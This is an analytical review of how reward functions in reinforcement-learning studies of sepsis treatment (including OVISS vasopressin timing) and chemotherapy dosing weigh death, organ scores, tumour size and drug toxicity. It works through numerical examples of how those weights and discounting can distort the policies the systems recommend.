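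Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) state that the SOFA score in *MedGym*, their benchmark of simulated sepsis patients, depends on the treatment as well as the patient. A vasopressor dose above 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute passes the last of four cut-offs, as does bilirubin above 12 mg/dL, a sign of severe liver failure. The reward is the negative of this SOFA score minus a further penalty for vasopressor use, and a separate safety measure also counts high vasopressor doses. Blood pressure, which vasopressors are meant to raise, is not among the six measurements that describe the simulated patient. The benchmark therefore counts vasopressor use against a treatment up to three times but reflects its main benefit only indirectly, for example through urine output.

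How much the overlap affects recommendations is unclear. Raghu's policy gave vasopressors sparingly, but so did the doctors it learned from. For patients with SOFA scores above 15, its recommendations differed from the doctors' treatment, which Raghu and colleagues attributed to a lack of data. Despite its heavier penalty, the 2022 system would have given vasopressors to 14.1% of patients in the first two hours after the onset of sepsis, compared with the 10.7% who received them. Perhaps the expected gain in survival outweighed the penalty, or perhaps the estimates were wrong. Retraining the same system without the circulation part of SOFA would isolate the effect of the overlap.

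### Later versions of the formula

Later papers have reused Raghu's weights. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) repeats the formula and its justification. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts the same three constants, citing Raghu, but its printed formula applies the lactate weight to SOFA as well. Read literally, that would make a one-point change in SOFA count for more than a rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate. In *medDreamer* (2025), Xu, Perera and colleagues use the formula with weights they describe as set by clinicians, but they do not print the values, so readers cannot work out how the reward weighs its terms against each other.

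*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) reuses all of Raghu's numbers and subtracts 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines, a penalty equal to a 33-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. To keep training stable, the system then divides the total by ten and limits it to between −2 and 2. Leaving the step rewards aside, a violation lowers a survivor's total from 1.5 to 0.5. For a patient who dies, it would lower the total from −1.5 to −2.5, but the limit stops it at −2. The penalty is therefore half as large if the patient dies, and because the total is already at the limit, any further worsening in SOFA or lactate doesn't lower it.

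Other designers have dropped death from the reward. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) uses only the change in SOFA and a term based on tanh(SOFA − 6), on the grounds that mortality rises sharply above a score of 6. Because tanh levels off, this second term barely changes when the sickest patients get much worse. The term changes by 1.52 when a patient's score rises from 5 to 7, but by only 0.04 when it rises from 8 to 12.

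*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses only the negative of the next SOFA score as its reward. This can favour early death if records stop when patients die. A patient who dies after three steps at a score of 15 loses 45 points, while one who recovers over 18 steps with an average score of 8 loses 144. *MedGym* also has no reward for survival, but it avoids this problem by scoring every simulated patient over the same 96 hours.

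SOFA is also a coarse measure of change. In an example from *TECM\** (2025), which concerns heparin for sepsis after surgery, platelet counts of 149 and 102 both score 1 but a count of 99 scores 2, so a large fall can leave the score unchanged while a tiny one raises it by a full point. *TECM\** replaces the steps with a smooth curve, as *MedGym* does, but this still assumes that a point of liver failure is as bad as a point of kidney failure. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) replaces SOFA with a mortality index learned from data, which predicted patients' outcomes better, and combines changes in that index with a reward at the end.

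*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* uses SOFA and lactate only to rule out treatments, then chooses among the rest using a survival reward, so it doesn't need to weight a SOFA point against a death.

### Policies trained on different rewards

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared policies by patients' outcomes because estimated values under different rewards are not comparable. They used 25,370 intensive care stays and trained the same algorithm, with the same settings, on several rewards. One reward counted only survival, and another combined survival with SOFA and lactate in a close variant of Raghu's formula. For each policy, they measured how far the doctors' doses were from its recommendations and whether patients did worse when the distance was larger, after adjusting for age, severity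 and other illnesses.

The survival-only and SOFA-lactate policies had nearly the same association with mortality. For both, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with about 65% higher odds of death in hospital. These results from old records don't suggest that adding SOFA and lactate to the reward produced a policy better aligned with survival.

Tan and colleagues also checked how well each reward's total tracked outcomes in the records. The survival-only reward had a higher correlation with days alive and free of organ support in the first week (0.38) than the SOFA-lactate reward (0.30), even though the latter's extra terms concern organ failure. This may be because the SOFA-lactate formula mostly scores changes. A patient who arrives with a SOFA score of 14 and improves to 7 earns more intermediate reward than one who arrives at 3 and stays there, although the second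 patient probably needed far less support. The correlations with death were almost identical, at −0.64 and −0.63, which suggests that the final reward still dominated the SOFA-lactate total, as Raghu and colleagues had intended for their own reward.

Tan and colleagues learned a third reward from discharge summaries. It did about as well on mortality and was more strongly linked to days free of organ support. The policy trained on organ-failure scores had done better in the *medR* experiment, but the separate reward function used to evaluate it may also have given weight to organ function.

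## Vasopressin timing in septic shock and the weights behind it

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with norepinephrine first. If the dose keeps rising, many add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to work out when to add it. Their study, known as OVISS, reduces the problem to a single hourly decision about whether to start vasopressin.

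The system learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, all already on norepinephrine. Each hour of a patient's record was one step, described by 14 measurements, including lactate, blood pressure and the SOFA score. A record ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care or reached 120 hours. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour.

### What each hour earns

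The main OVISS article describes the reward as a weighted combination of death in hospital, lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose, but gives the weights only in its supplement. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reuses the reward and lists its weights. Four of its six authors also worked on OVISS. The Bottom Line, a website that appraises intensive care studies, gives the same list in its review, *OVISS*.

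Most of the rewards for an hour depend on what happens after it. An hour's reward includes 3 points if SOFA falls within the next six hours, so one lasting fall can add points to each of the six hours before it. The last column of the table adds up these repeated rewards.

| Event | Points | Most that one lasting change can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Patient alive for another hour | +1 | 1 |
| SOFA falls within six hours | +3 | 18 |
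| Lactate falls within six hours | +1 | 6 |
| Blood pressure below 65 mmHg recovers within four hours | +1 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls within four hours | +1 | 4 |
| Death in hospital | −20 | −20 |

The Bottom Line objects to this double-counting, since reinforcement learning already counts future rewards. The double-counting also makes the weights misleading. A one-point fall in SOFA that lasts can earn 18 points, nearly as much as a death subtracts, even though the listed weight for a death is almost seven times the weight for a fall in SOFA.

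The reward adds points when a patient's SOFA score falls but subtracts none when it rises. If a patient's score rises from 7 to 8, stays there for six hours and then returns to 7, each of those six hours earns 3 points, for a total of 18. A patient who stays at 7 throughout earns none of these points. A five-point drop in SOFA earns no more than a one-point drop.

When Zou and colleagues applied this reward to records from two public databases, patients earned an average of 2.13 points per step and 112 points per stay. The penalty for a death therefore equals the points from about nine average hours of treatment. In *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its worked example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn that small repeated rewards can outweigh the penalty for death. They suggest repeating the analysis with weights that make this impossible. Each hour adds at most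 7 points and a record lasts at most 120 hours, so a penalty of more than 840 points would always outweigh the accumulated rewards.

### Early recovery and late death

The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies there after 44 hours. If we count only the hourly point and the 20-point death penalty, the first patient earns 24 points and the second earns 44 − 20 = 24.

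Discounting makes the comparison slightly worse. With γ = 0.99, a patient who survives and whose record ends after n hours has a return of

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

Death in hour n subtracts 20 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ from that total. The break-even point moves from 44 hours to about 42 because discounting shrinks the final penalty more than the earlier hourly points.

| Course | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.99 |
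|---|---|---|
| Leaves intensive care after 24 hours and survives | 24 | 21.4 |
| Dies after 24 hours | 4 | 5.6 |
| Dies after 44 hours | 24 | 22.8 |
| Dies after 120 hours | 100 | 64.0 |
| Still alive in intensive care at 120 hours, and survives | 120 | 70.1 |

Among patients whose records are equally long, survival always scores higher than death. Comparing records of different lengths is a problem because in OVISS the length depends partly on how quickly patients recover. A patient who comes off norepinephrine after 12 hours has a 24-hour record and earns 24 hourly points, while one who needs it for 60 hours earns 72. If both survive, the slower recovery scores 48 points more, over twice the penalty for a death.

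This is the reverse of the problem with Chen and colleagues' SOFA reward, which can favour early death. Here a patient earns points for each extra hour but stops earning them on recovery. This could be fixed simply by continuing to give survivors the hourly point until hour 120, whether or not they are still in shock. Both patients above would then earn 120 points, and a patient who died after 44 hours would still earn 24. Neither list of the reward's terms includes these extra points for survivors.

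The flaw could make the system recommend vasopressin more or less often, depending on the patient. If vasopressin helps patients come off norepinephrine sooner, their records end sooner and they earn fewer hourly points, which counts against the drug. The drug earns more points if it keeps very sick patients alive longer.

### Exchanging one drug for another

Other parts of the reward favour vasopressin. Adding it supports blood pressure, so doctors can lower the norepinephrine dose. The lower dose earns a point, and the reward subtracts nothing for the vasopressin itself.

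SOFA adds to this advantage. The original score, which Kalimouttou and colleagues cite, counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard conversion in which 0.03 units per minute of vasopressin is equivalent to about 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min) of norepinephrine. For a patient on 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, the median dose at which the OVISS system recommended starting vasopressin, replacing half with vasopressin lowers the norepinephrine dose to 0.10 and the circulation part of SOFA from 4 points to 3. The patient still receives about as much blood pressure support, but the change can earn 18 points for SOFA and 4 for norepinephrine, which together exceed the 20-point penalty for death.

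Lower norepinephrine doses may well be good for patients, since high doses can strain the heart. But the reward doesn't count vasopressin's own harms, and it also leaves out a likely benefit. In its review of nine trials, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign found that adding vasopressin possibly increased loss of blood supply to the fingers and toes (relative risk 2.87, confidence interval 0.84 to 9.82) and probably reduced atrial fibrillation (relative risk 0.66, confidence interval 0.42 to 1.05).

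### Results at other hospitals

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the learned rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, compared with the 31% who received it, or about 5,700 more patients. It also tended to start earlier in the illness:

| At the start of vasopressin (median) | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
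| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The difference in start time is small, and at the Boston hospital the rule started vasopressin an hour later than doctors did. The rule differs more from doctors in how many patients receive the drug and how ill they are when they start it.

The rule's estimated average reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52), based on weighted importance sampling, the method also used to evaluate the AI Clinician. In the 628 California patients held back for testing, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

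The 31 points can't be read as lives saved. About 41% of the patients in the test data died in hospital, so preventing all those deaths would remove an average penalty of only about 8 points. If the 31 is measured in the same points, at least 23 must come from longer records and from better SOFA scores, lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine doses. The longer records may come both from patients who would otherwise have died and from patients who simply stayed in shock for longer.

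The results for separate parts of the reward don't settle the matter. Kalimouttou and colleagues report gains of 29 for mortality, 32 for blood pressure, 28 for SOFA, 35 for norepinephrine and 25 for lactate. These add up to 149, so they can't be shares of the total of 31. The mortality figure is larger than the 20 points that a death subtracts, so it must be on a different scale or include the hourly points.

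A second analysis looked at deaths directly. In each hour, it compared patients whose doctors had done what the rule recommended with patients whose doctors had not, adjusting for recorded differences between them. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). This is better evidence of a benefit than the 31 points, because it doesn't depend on the reward's weights once the rule has been learned. But it is less direct than it sounds, because the rule and the doctors started vasopressin in the same hour for only 338 (14%) of the 2,362 patients for whom both started it.

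### How much confounding would explain it

Doctors who added vasopressin early may also have given antibiotics sooner or watched their patients more closely. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. To gauge how much such gaps matter, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, the strength that a hidden factor's links with both agreement and death would need to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio R, turned over if necessary so that it is above 1, the formula is

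E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here R is √(1/0.81), or 1.11, which gives the reported E of 1.46. After the analysis's adjustments, a hidden factor that made both agreement and survival about 46% more likely would be enough to explain the association. The weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives an E of 1.27, so a much weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Murray and colleagues call this moderate robustness, and list antibiotics, culture results, control of the infection and other vasopressors among the factors missing from the data.

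Two further checks tested for associations that should not exist. The first tested whether agreement was associated with deaths falling in odd or even time blocks, and found an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The second tested a rule that starts vasopressin two hours into shock for every patient, and found an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither differed significantly from 1, but the first estimate is almost as far from 1 as the main result, so that check could easily have missed a bias large enough to matter. Adding hospital and intensive care unit information to the analysis of the Pittsburgh data gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

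### Changing the weights

Kalimouttou and colleagues also retrained the system under different assumptions. When they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio for death moved to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association was no longer significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave the parts of the reward equal weight.

The last change may have been very small. The Bottom Line interprets it as applying to every part of the reward except death. Lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine already had a weight of 1, so the only difference would be that a fall in SOFA earned 1 point instead of 3. The benefit would then depend on a SOFA weight of 3, which The Bottom Line considers arbitrary. Murray and colleagues say the change diluted the importance of mortality, which suggests they think the penalty for death shrank too. If so, death lost most of its weight,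 and a worse result is less surprising.

The new rules could still be useful despite losing significance. The interval for γ = 0.95 still includes 0.81, and a different reward produces a different rule, which may agree with doctors in fewer cases and so be harder to test. A weight of 3 could even be right because SOFA predicts survival well. But nobody argued for 3 over 1 beforehand, so a hospital deciding whether to use the rule would need a reason other than the better result to prefer the original weights.

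The loss under two-hour steps is more worrying in one respect, because nobody chooses the length of a step for medical reasons. Lengthening the step also changes the reward, even if the weights stay the same. If a patient still earns 1 point per step, survival earns half as much per day, while a death still subtracts 20. Discounting at 0.99 per step also becomes weaker per hour. Unless the designers adjusted for both, the two-hour version tested different priorities as well as less frequent decisions.

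Murray and colleagues also want to see much lower discount factors, such as 0.5 to 0.7, to separate short-term effects from long-term ones. That could be informative, but it conflicts with their wish for a version in which mortality dominates, because at γ = 0.5 a death six hours away would lower the value of the current decision by only about 0.3 points.

### The case for earlier vasopressin

Some of the evidence for the rule does not depend on the reward. Patients in septic shock often have too little of their own vasopressin, so replacing it early makes biological sense. VASST, the largest trial of adding vasopressin to norepinephrine, found no clear difference in 28-day mortality overall (35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine alone). Among patients in less severe shock, mortality was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% with norepinephrine alone. Kalimouttou and colleagues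 note that this fits a rule that starts vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses, although the difference in effect between the severity groups was not significant (P = 0.10).

The estimated benefit is also smaller than the odds ratio makes it look. Murray and colleagues think the benefit is larger than expected from trials, citing a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for drugs of this type. With about 41% of patients dying, an odds ratio of 0.81 in every hour corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.85 over the whole stay. The nine trials pooled by the Surviving Sepsis Campaign give 0.89 (0.79 to 1.01) for adding vasopressin rather than raising norepinephrine. The OVISS estimate is within that range, though the trials did not test its rule for when to start vasopressin.

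The kidney result is harder to believe. Treatment that agreed with the rule was associated with an odds ratio of 0.47 for needing dialysis or similar treatment, with a narrow interval of 0.46 to 0.49. Two randomised trials of vasopressin as the first drug found a relative risk of 0.70 (0.53 to 0.92). These trials support a kidney benefit, but the much larger effect in OVISS may partly reflect which patients were treated in agreement with the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may accompany closer monitoring. If so, a hospital that adopted the rule without monitoring its patients more closely would see less benefit.

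The comparisons with simpler rules don't show that doctors need a learned one. Three simple rules did worse than the doctors: starting vasopressin at a lactate above 4 mmol/L, at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, or after 12 hours of low blood pressure. Murray and colleagues object that all three start vasopressin late by current standards. They propose testing a lactate above 2 mmol/L, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25 µg/kg/min, or six hours of shock. If one of these did as well as OVISS, doctors could use it without a computer. The OVISS analysis gave a neutral result when restricted to patients whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours, which may mean that starting fairly early matters more than following the learned rule's exact timing.

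Zhang and colleagues later found no benefit from starting vasopressin early. They used records from two of the databases in the OVISS test to compare patients who received vasopressin within about three hours of shock with those who received norepinephrine alone. In the Boston data, 53.8% of the vasopressin group died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of the norepinephrine group, but the vasopressin group was much sicker at the start. After adjustment, mortality was 1.6 percentage points higher with vasopressin, and the interval ran from 7.8 points lower to 5.5 points higher. This doesn't refute OVISS, because the interval includes a large benefit and the comparison used a fixed window instead of the learned rule. Zhang and colleagues also cite another retrospective analysis that favoured starting vasopressin within six hours.

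The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines cite OVISS, but not as the basis for a recommendation. They suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine doses are rising, based on the trials. They report that panel members typically start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min and describe the OVISS median of 0.20 as similar. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would first require randomised trials. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautions that OVISS "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians at these decisions.

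### Putting a price on the dose

Zou and colleagues also trained systems that recommend both drugs, using a simpler reward that makes vasopressor use itself costly. Survival earns +10 and death −10. At every step, the reward is

reward = −0.1 × (v + 2n − 1)

where v is 1 if the patient is on vasopressin and 0 if not, and n is the norepinephrine dose, up to 0.5 µg/kg/min. A patient on vasopressin and the maximum norepinephrine dose loses 0.1 points per step. A patient on almost no norepinephrine and no vasopressin gains nearly 0.1.

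Death scores 20 points less than survival. Without discounting, it takes 200 steps at full dose to lose that many points. Full dose scores 0.2 points less per step than the lowest dose, so the difference between them reaches 20 points after 100 steps. The average stay in these data was about 53 steps, so keeping a patient on full dose throughout would lower the total reward by 10.6 points compared with the lowest dose, as much as a 53-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival would.

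Discounting makes the drug penalty much larger relative to the survival reward than a designer would expect from the ±10 and the 0.1. Zou and colleagues set γ at 0.95. At the start of a 53-step stay, the 20-point difference between survival and death is therefore worth only 20 × 0.95⁵², or about 1.4 points. The added penalty for giving the full dose instead of the lowest dose exceeds that after only nine steps.

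The formula also gives vasopressin the same penalty as 0.5 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, five times the amount it replaces under the standard conversion. Replacing 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with vasopressin therefore removes a penalty of 0.02 points per step and adds one of 0.1. The OVISS reward gives points for the same replacement, and the two rewards come from overlapping teams in the same year.

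Even with this penalty, the system that decided only on vasopressin recommended it at a rate of 79.8%, compared with 38.8% for doctors. Its estimated value was only 0.028 points higher than theirs, which equals 0.14 percentage points of survival without discounting. Under the same reward, systems that also chose norepinephrine doses recommended vasopressin at rates from 12.4% to 100%. The rate depended on how the designers divided the norepinephrine doses, what kind of network they used and how strongly they discouraged choices that doctors rarely made.

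## Chemotherapy dosing with points for tumour size, side effects and death

Chemotherapy rewards have usually included a separate term for the drug's harm, unlike the AI Clinician's reward, which counted only survival. Researchers have also worked mostly with simulated patients, so they chose both how much the harm counts in the reward and how the drug causes it in the simulation.

In an early and influential paper, *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng proposed trials in which patients receive randomly varied doses and an algorithm learns from the results which dose suits which patient. They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated patients with an invented, generic cancer, treated monthly for six months.

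### The simulated patient and the points

Two numbers describe each patient, tumour size and toxicity (the loss of wellness, so higher is worse). Both start at random values between 0 and 2. The monthly dose, D, runs from 0 to a maximum of 1, and the two numbers change each month as follows:

change in toxicity = 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

change in tumour size = 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

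If tumour size or toxicity has fallen below its starting value, the right-hand side uses the starting value instead. A tumour that reaches zero never returns. The risk of death in a month depends on the sum of the two numbers at the end of it:

hazard = exp(μ₀ + toxicity + tumour size)

chance of surviving the month = exp(−hazard)

The reward then assigns points for each month, without discounting.

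| Event in a month | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient dies | −60 |
| Toxicity rises by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Toxicity falls by 0.5 or more | +5 |
| Tumour grows by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Tumour shrinks by 0.5 or more but remains | +5 |
| No tumour at the end of the month | +15 |

Zhao and colleagues say they penalise death heavily, at 60 points, because overall survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials, and they describe the 15 points as a bonus for a cure. They don't explain why they chose 60 and 15. With these values, a sharp rise in toxicity counts as much as 8.3 percentage points of a patient's chance of survival (5/60), and a month without a tumour counts as much as 25 percentage points (15/60).

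As printed, the formula gives the 15 points for every month that ends with no tumour, so a cure in the third month earns 60 points by the sixth, the same number that a death subtracts. The paper's example patient started with a toxicity of 0.30 and a tumour size of 1.05 and received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00. The tumour disappeared in the third month, and the learned policy then gave almost no drug.

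The cut-offs of 0.5 have odd effects. A tumour can grow by 0.4 every month with no points deducted. Half of the patients start with a tumour size above 1, and they can never earn the points for recovering from toxicity, because even with no drug their toxicity falls by slightly less than 0.5 a month.

In the equations, raising the dose lowers tumour size by exactly as much as it raises toxicity, and the hazard weights the two equally. The dose therefore has no effect on that month's risk of death unless it eliminates the tumour. It does affect the risk in later months, when toxicity speeds up tumour growth and the tumour worsens toxicity.

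### One patient under two plans

Take a patient who starts with no toxicity and a tumour of 1.5, and set μ₀ at −4. One plan gives the full dose until the tumour is gone and then stops. The other gives a steady dose of 0.4, which had the best survival of the ten fixed doses that Zhao and colleagues tested. If the patient stays alive, the two plans go like this:

| Month | Full dose: tumour | Full dose: toxicity | Full dose: points | Steady dose: tumour | Steady dose: toxicity | Steady dose: points |
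|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.50 | −5 | 1.74 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.25 | −5 | 1.88 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.00 | +10 | 2.01 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.55 | +15 | 2.16 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.10 | +15 | 2.32 | 0.37 | 0 |

The chance of surviving all six months is 31.6% with the full dose and 37.1% with the steady dose. The full-dose plan earns 30 points if the patient survives, but many patients die before collecting them, so its average before the death penalty is 7.5 points. The steady plan averages 0. The recommendation then depends on the penalty for death:

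| Penalty for death | Full dose until cured | Steady dose | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −33.5 | −37.7 | Full dose |
| 120 | −74.6 | −75.5 | Full dose |
| 180 | −115.6 | −113.2 | Steady dose |

With the published penalty of 60 for a death, five or six more patients in every 100 die within six months under the plan that scores higher. The other plan scores higher only if the penalty is above about 137.

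That doesn't make a penalty of 60 too low. The simulation stops after six months, when the patients on the full-dose plan have no tumour and their toxicity is falling. Their risk of death in the sixth month is 14% and declining, compared with 24% and rising on the steady dose. A larger penalty for death favours the steady dose only because the simulation counts no deaths after month six. The cure bonus partly makes up for this because the plan earns it repeatedly while patients are tumour-free. If the 15 points came only once, the full-dose plan would average −2.7 points before any penalty for death, and the steady dose would score higher whatever the penalty.

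Across 200 new simulated patients, the survival probability was 44% under the learned policies and 38% under the best fixed dose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how changing the points would affect the regimens the system finds, and they call for clinicians to help design the reward. Their model also leaves out the difference between reversible and irreversible toxicity, which they say could be enormous. All toxicity in the simulator wears off when treatment stops, but some real nerve or heart damage is permanent.

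*Kosorok Lecture* (Kosorok, 2013) describes a 2011 study in which the same group rewarded only overall survival in simulated lung cancer patients. The simulator tracked both quality of life and tumour size, but the reward gave no points for quality of life, as with the AI Clinician. Other researchers have kept the 2009 simulator but ranked outcomes instead of scoring them.

### Charging for each dose

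Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen Selection*, had no measure of side effects to put in their reward. Their simulator, based on data from adults with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, produced only one output, the tumour's average diameter. They therefore penalised the treatment itself, which they call an action-derived reward:

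reward at each step = fall in diameter − penalty × fraction of a full dose

reward at the end = 10 × total fall in diameter

They tried two treatments, temozolomide and PCV. Temozolomide is a single drug that the simulated patients could receive monthly for up to 30 cycles. PCV combines three drugs, is generally considered more toxic, and was available every six weeks for up to six cycles. The small penalty was 1 for both treatments despite the difference in toxicity, but the large penalty was 5 for temozolomide and 10 for PCV.

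Yauney and Shah describe these values as the reduction in diameter needed to make one treatment cycle worthwhile, which is true only if the step reward is considered alone. The reductions at each step add up to the total reduction, and the final reward adds ten times that total. Without discounting, each millimetre of lasting shrinkage therefore earns 11 points. Even with a penalty of 5, a cycle of temozolomide is worthwhile if it leaves the tumour about half a millimetre smaller at the end.

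The penalties still cut treatment sharply. These results are for 50 simulated patients who all received the same schedule of full doses:

| Treatment | Penalty per full dose | Doses given | Average reduction in diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temozolomide, standard schedule | – | 30 | 62.2% |
| Temozolomide, learned | 0 | 29 | 62.2% |
| Temozolomide, learned | 1 | 9 | 54.1% |
| Temozolomide, learned | 5 | 5 | 46.3% |
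| PCV, standard schedule | – | 6 | 19.3% |
| PCV, learned | 0 | 6 | 19.3% |
| PCV, learned | 1 | 4 | 13.3% |
| PCV, learned | 10 | 3 | 8.1% |

With no penalty, the system gave almost as much treatment as it could, much like the standard schedules. The small penalty removed 21 of the 30 temozolomide doses and reduced tumour shrinkage by 8 percentage points. The simulation does not model side effects, so it cannot show how many the removed doses would have caused, or whether avoiding them would justify the lost shrinkage. The penalty assumes that harm is proportional to dose. It is the same for the first dose as for the thirtieth, and the same for a patient whose blood counts have collapsed as for one with few symptoms.

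Some patients also did badly, which the averages don't show. In five of the experiments with penalties, between one and 14 patients had tumours that grew but would have shrunk on the standard schedule. One patient's tumour grew by 6% instead of shrinking by 70%. Most of these cases came from experiments with a single schedule for everyone, in which withholding a dose avoids 50 penalties at once but may leave a few patients undertreated.

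Yauney and Shah also tried capping treatment at a third of the standard number of doses. With temozolomide, tumours still shrank by 35 to 40% on average. With only two cycles of PCV, tumours grew by 15% when the system treated patients individually and by 27% when it gave everyone the same schedule.

The method can apply to any treatment with a recorded dose. Yauney and Shah suggested penalising vasopressors and fluids in sepsis, but warned that a large enough penalty could reduce the use of these treatments even if patients did worse. Zou and colleagues' later penalty on vasopressin and norepinephrine follows the same logic.

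### Toxicity as accumulated drug

Later studies have looked for something closer to toxicity than a count of doses. Alizade and Hajipour (2026), in *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, simulated lung cancer treatment with cisplatin, docetaxel and irinotecan. Toxicity in their model is a running total of past drug concentrations, which the body gradually clears. The daily reward is

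reward = 50 × (fraction of the tumour removed) − 0.5 × (total toxicity above a threshold)

Toxicity below the threshold does not reduce the reward. Above it, removing another 10% of the tumour in a day adds 5 points, which offsets 10 units of excess toxicity. The first term depends on the proportion of the tumour removed, so cutting a tumour from 1,000 cells to 900 adds the same 5 points as cutting it from 400 billion to 360 billion. The reward can therefore be higher for a treatment that exceeds the toxicity threshold to kill cells that no scan could detect.

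Other points in the reward can thus offset the penalty for severe toxicity, so separate limits have to protect against it. The controller reduces or withholds doses as toxicity approaches a set level, and no dose may exceed 50 mg per square metre of body surface. Alizade and Hajipour point out that this is no higher than the guideline doses for each drug, which are 50 to 75 mg for cisplatin. But the guideline doses are for a whole treatment cycle, while the simulator can give a dose every day, so two days at the limit would exceed the maximum guideline dose for a cycle of cisplatin.

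The learned schedule left 80 tumour cells out of an initial 460 billion, with a final toxicity of 223. A conventional controller left 17,583 cells, with a toxicity of 202. The toxicity units don't correspond to any symptom or blood test, so it's unclear how much harm the extra 21 units represent and which result is better for a patient.

Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, object to rewards that designers adjust by hand. They took theirs from optimal control, a branch of mathematics that finds the course of action with the lowest total cost. The system minimises

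cost = 500 × final tumour + total over time of (400 × tumour + 4,000 × dose)

and its reward is the negative of this cost. Toxicity here is just the current dose. One unit of dose for a year costs as much as ten units of tumour for a year, and the cost rises in a straight line, so a very high dose is no worse per unit than a low one. Enough tumour reduction can justify any dose up to the maximum of 3.

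The weight of 4,000 restrained treatment very little, although it is much larger than 400 and 500. One of the learned policies gave 26.7 of a possible 30 units of drug over ten simulated years. Deriving the reward from a cost function makes it consistent with the control problem, and it let Kidane and colleagues check their policies against a mathematical benchmark. But it doesn't show that the weights are right. The team took them from earlier studies, so the reward still depends on a value judgement made in earlier work.

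### Toxicity as damage to healthy cells

Chemotherapy often damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021), in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, simulated the marrow alongside the tumour and rewarded the system for preserving it:

reward = bone marrow cells − (b/2) × (1 − dose)²

The reward sums this expression over each day, with the dose between 0 and 1. The second term penalises withholding the drug, on the assumption that more drug means less cancer, and no term measures the tumour itself. A full dose therefore earns the same reward whether the patient's tumour is resistant to the drug or shrinking.

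Because of the square, lowering the dose from 100% to 90% reduces the reward by one nineteenth as much as lowering it from 10% to zero, so the reward favours trimming doses over stopping treatment. Eastman and colleagues explain that with a large b the system gives as much drug as possible even if it devastates the marrow, while a small b protects the marrow and kills less cancer. Drug delivered, rather than tumour shrinkage, can therefore offset severe harm in the reward. The researchers also give an alternative formula that subtracts the number of cancer cells directly, and say that the choice of formula would be extremely important in a clinic but is outside the scope of their study.

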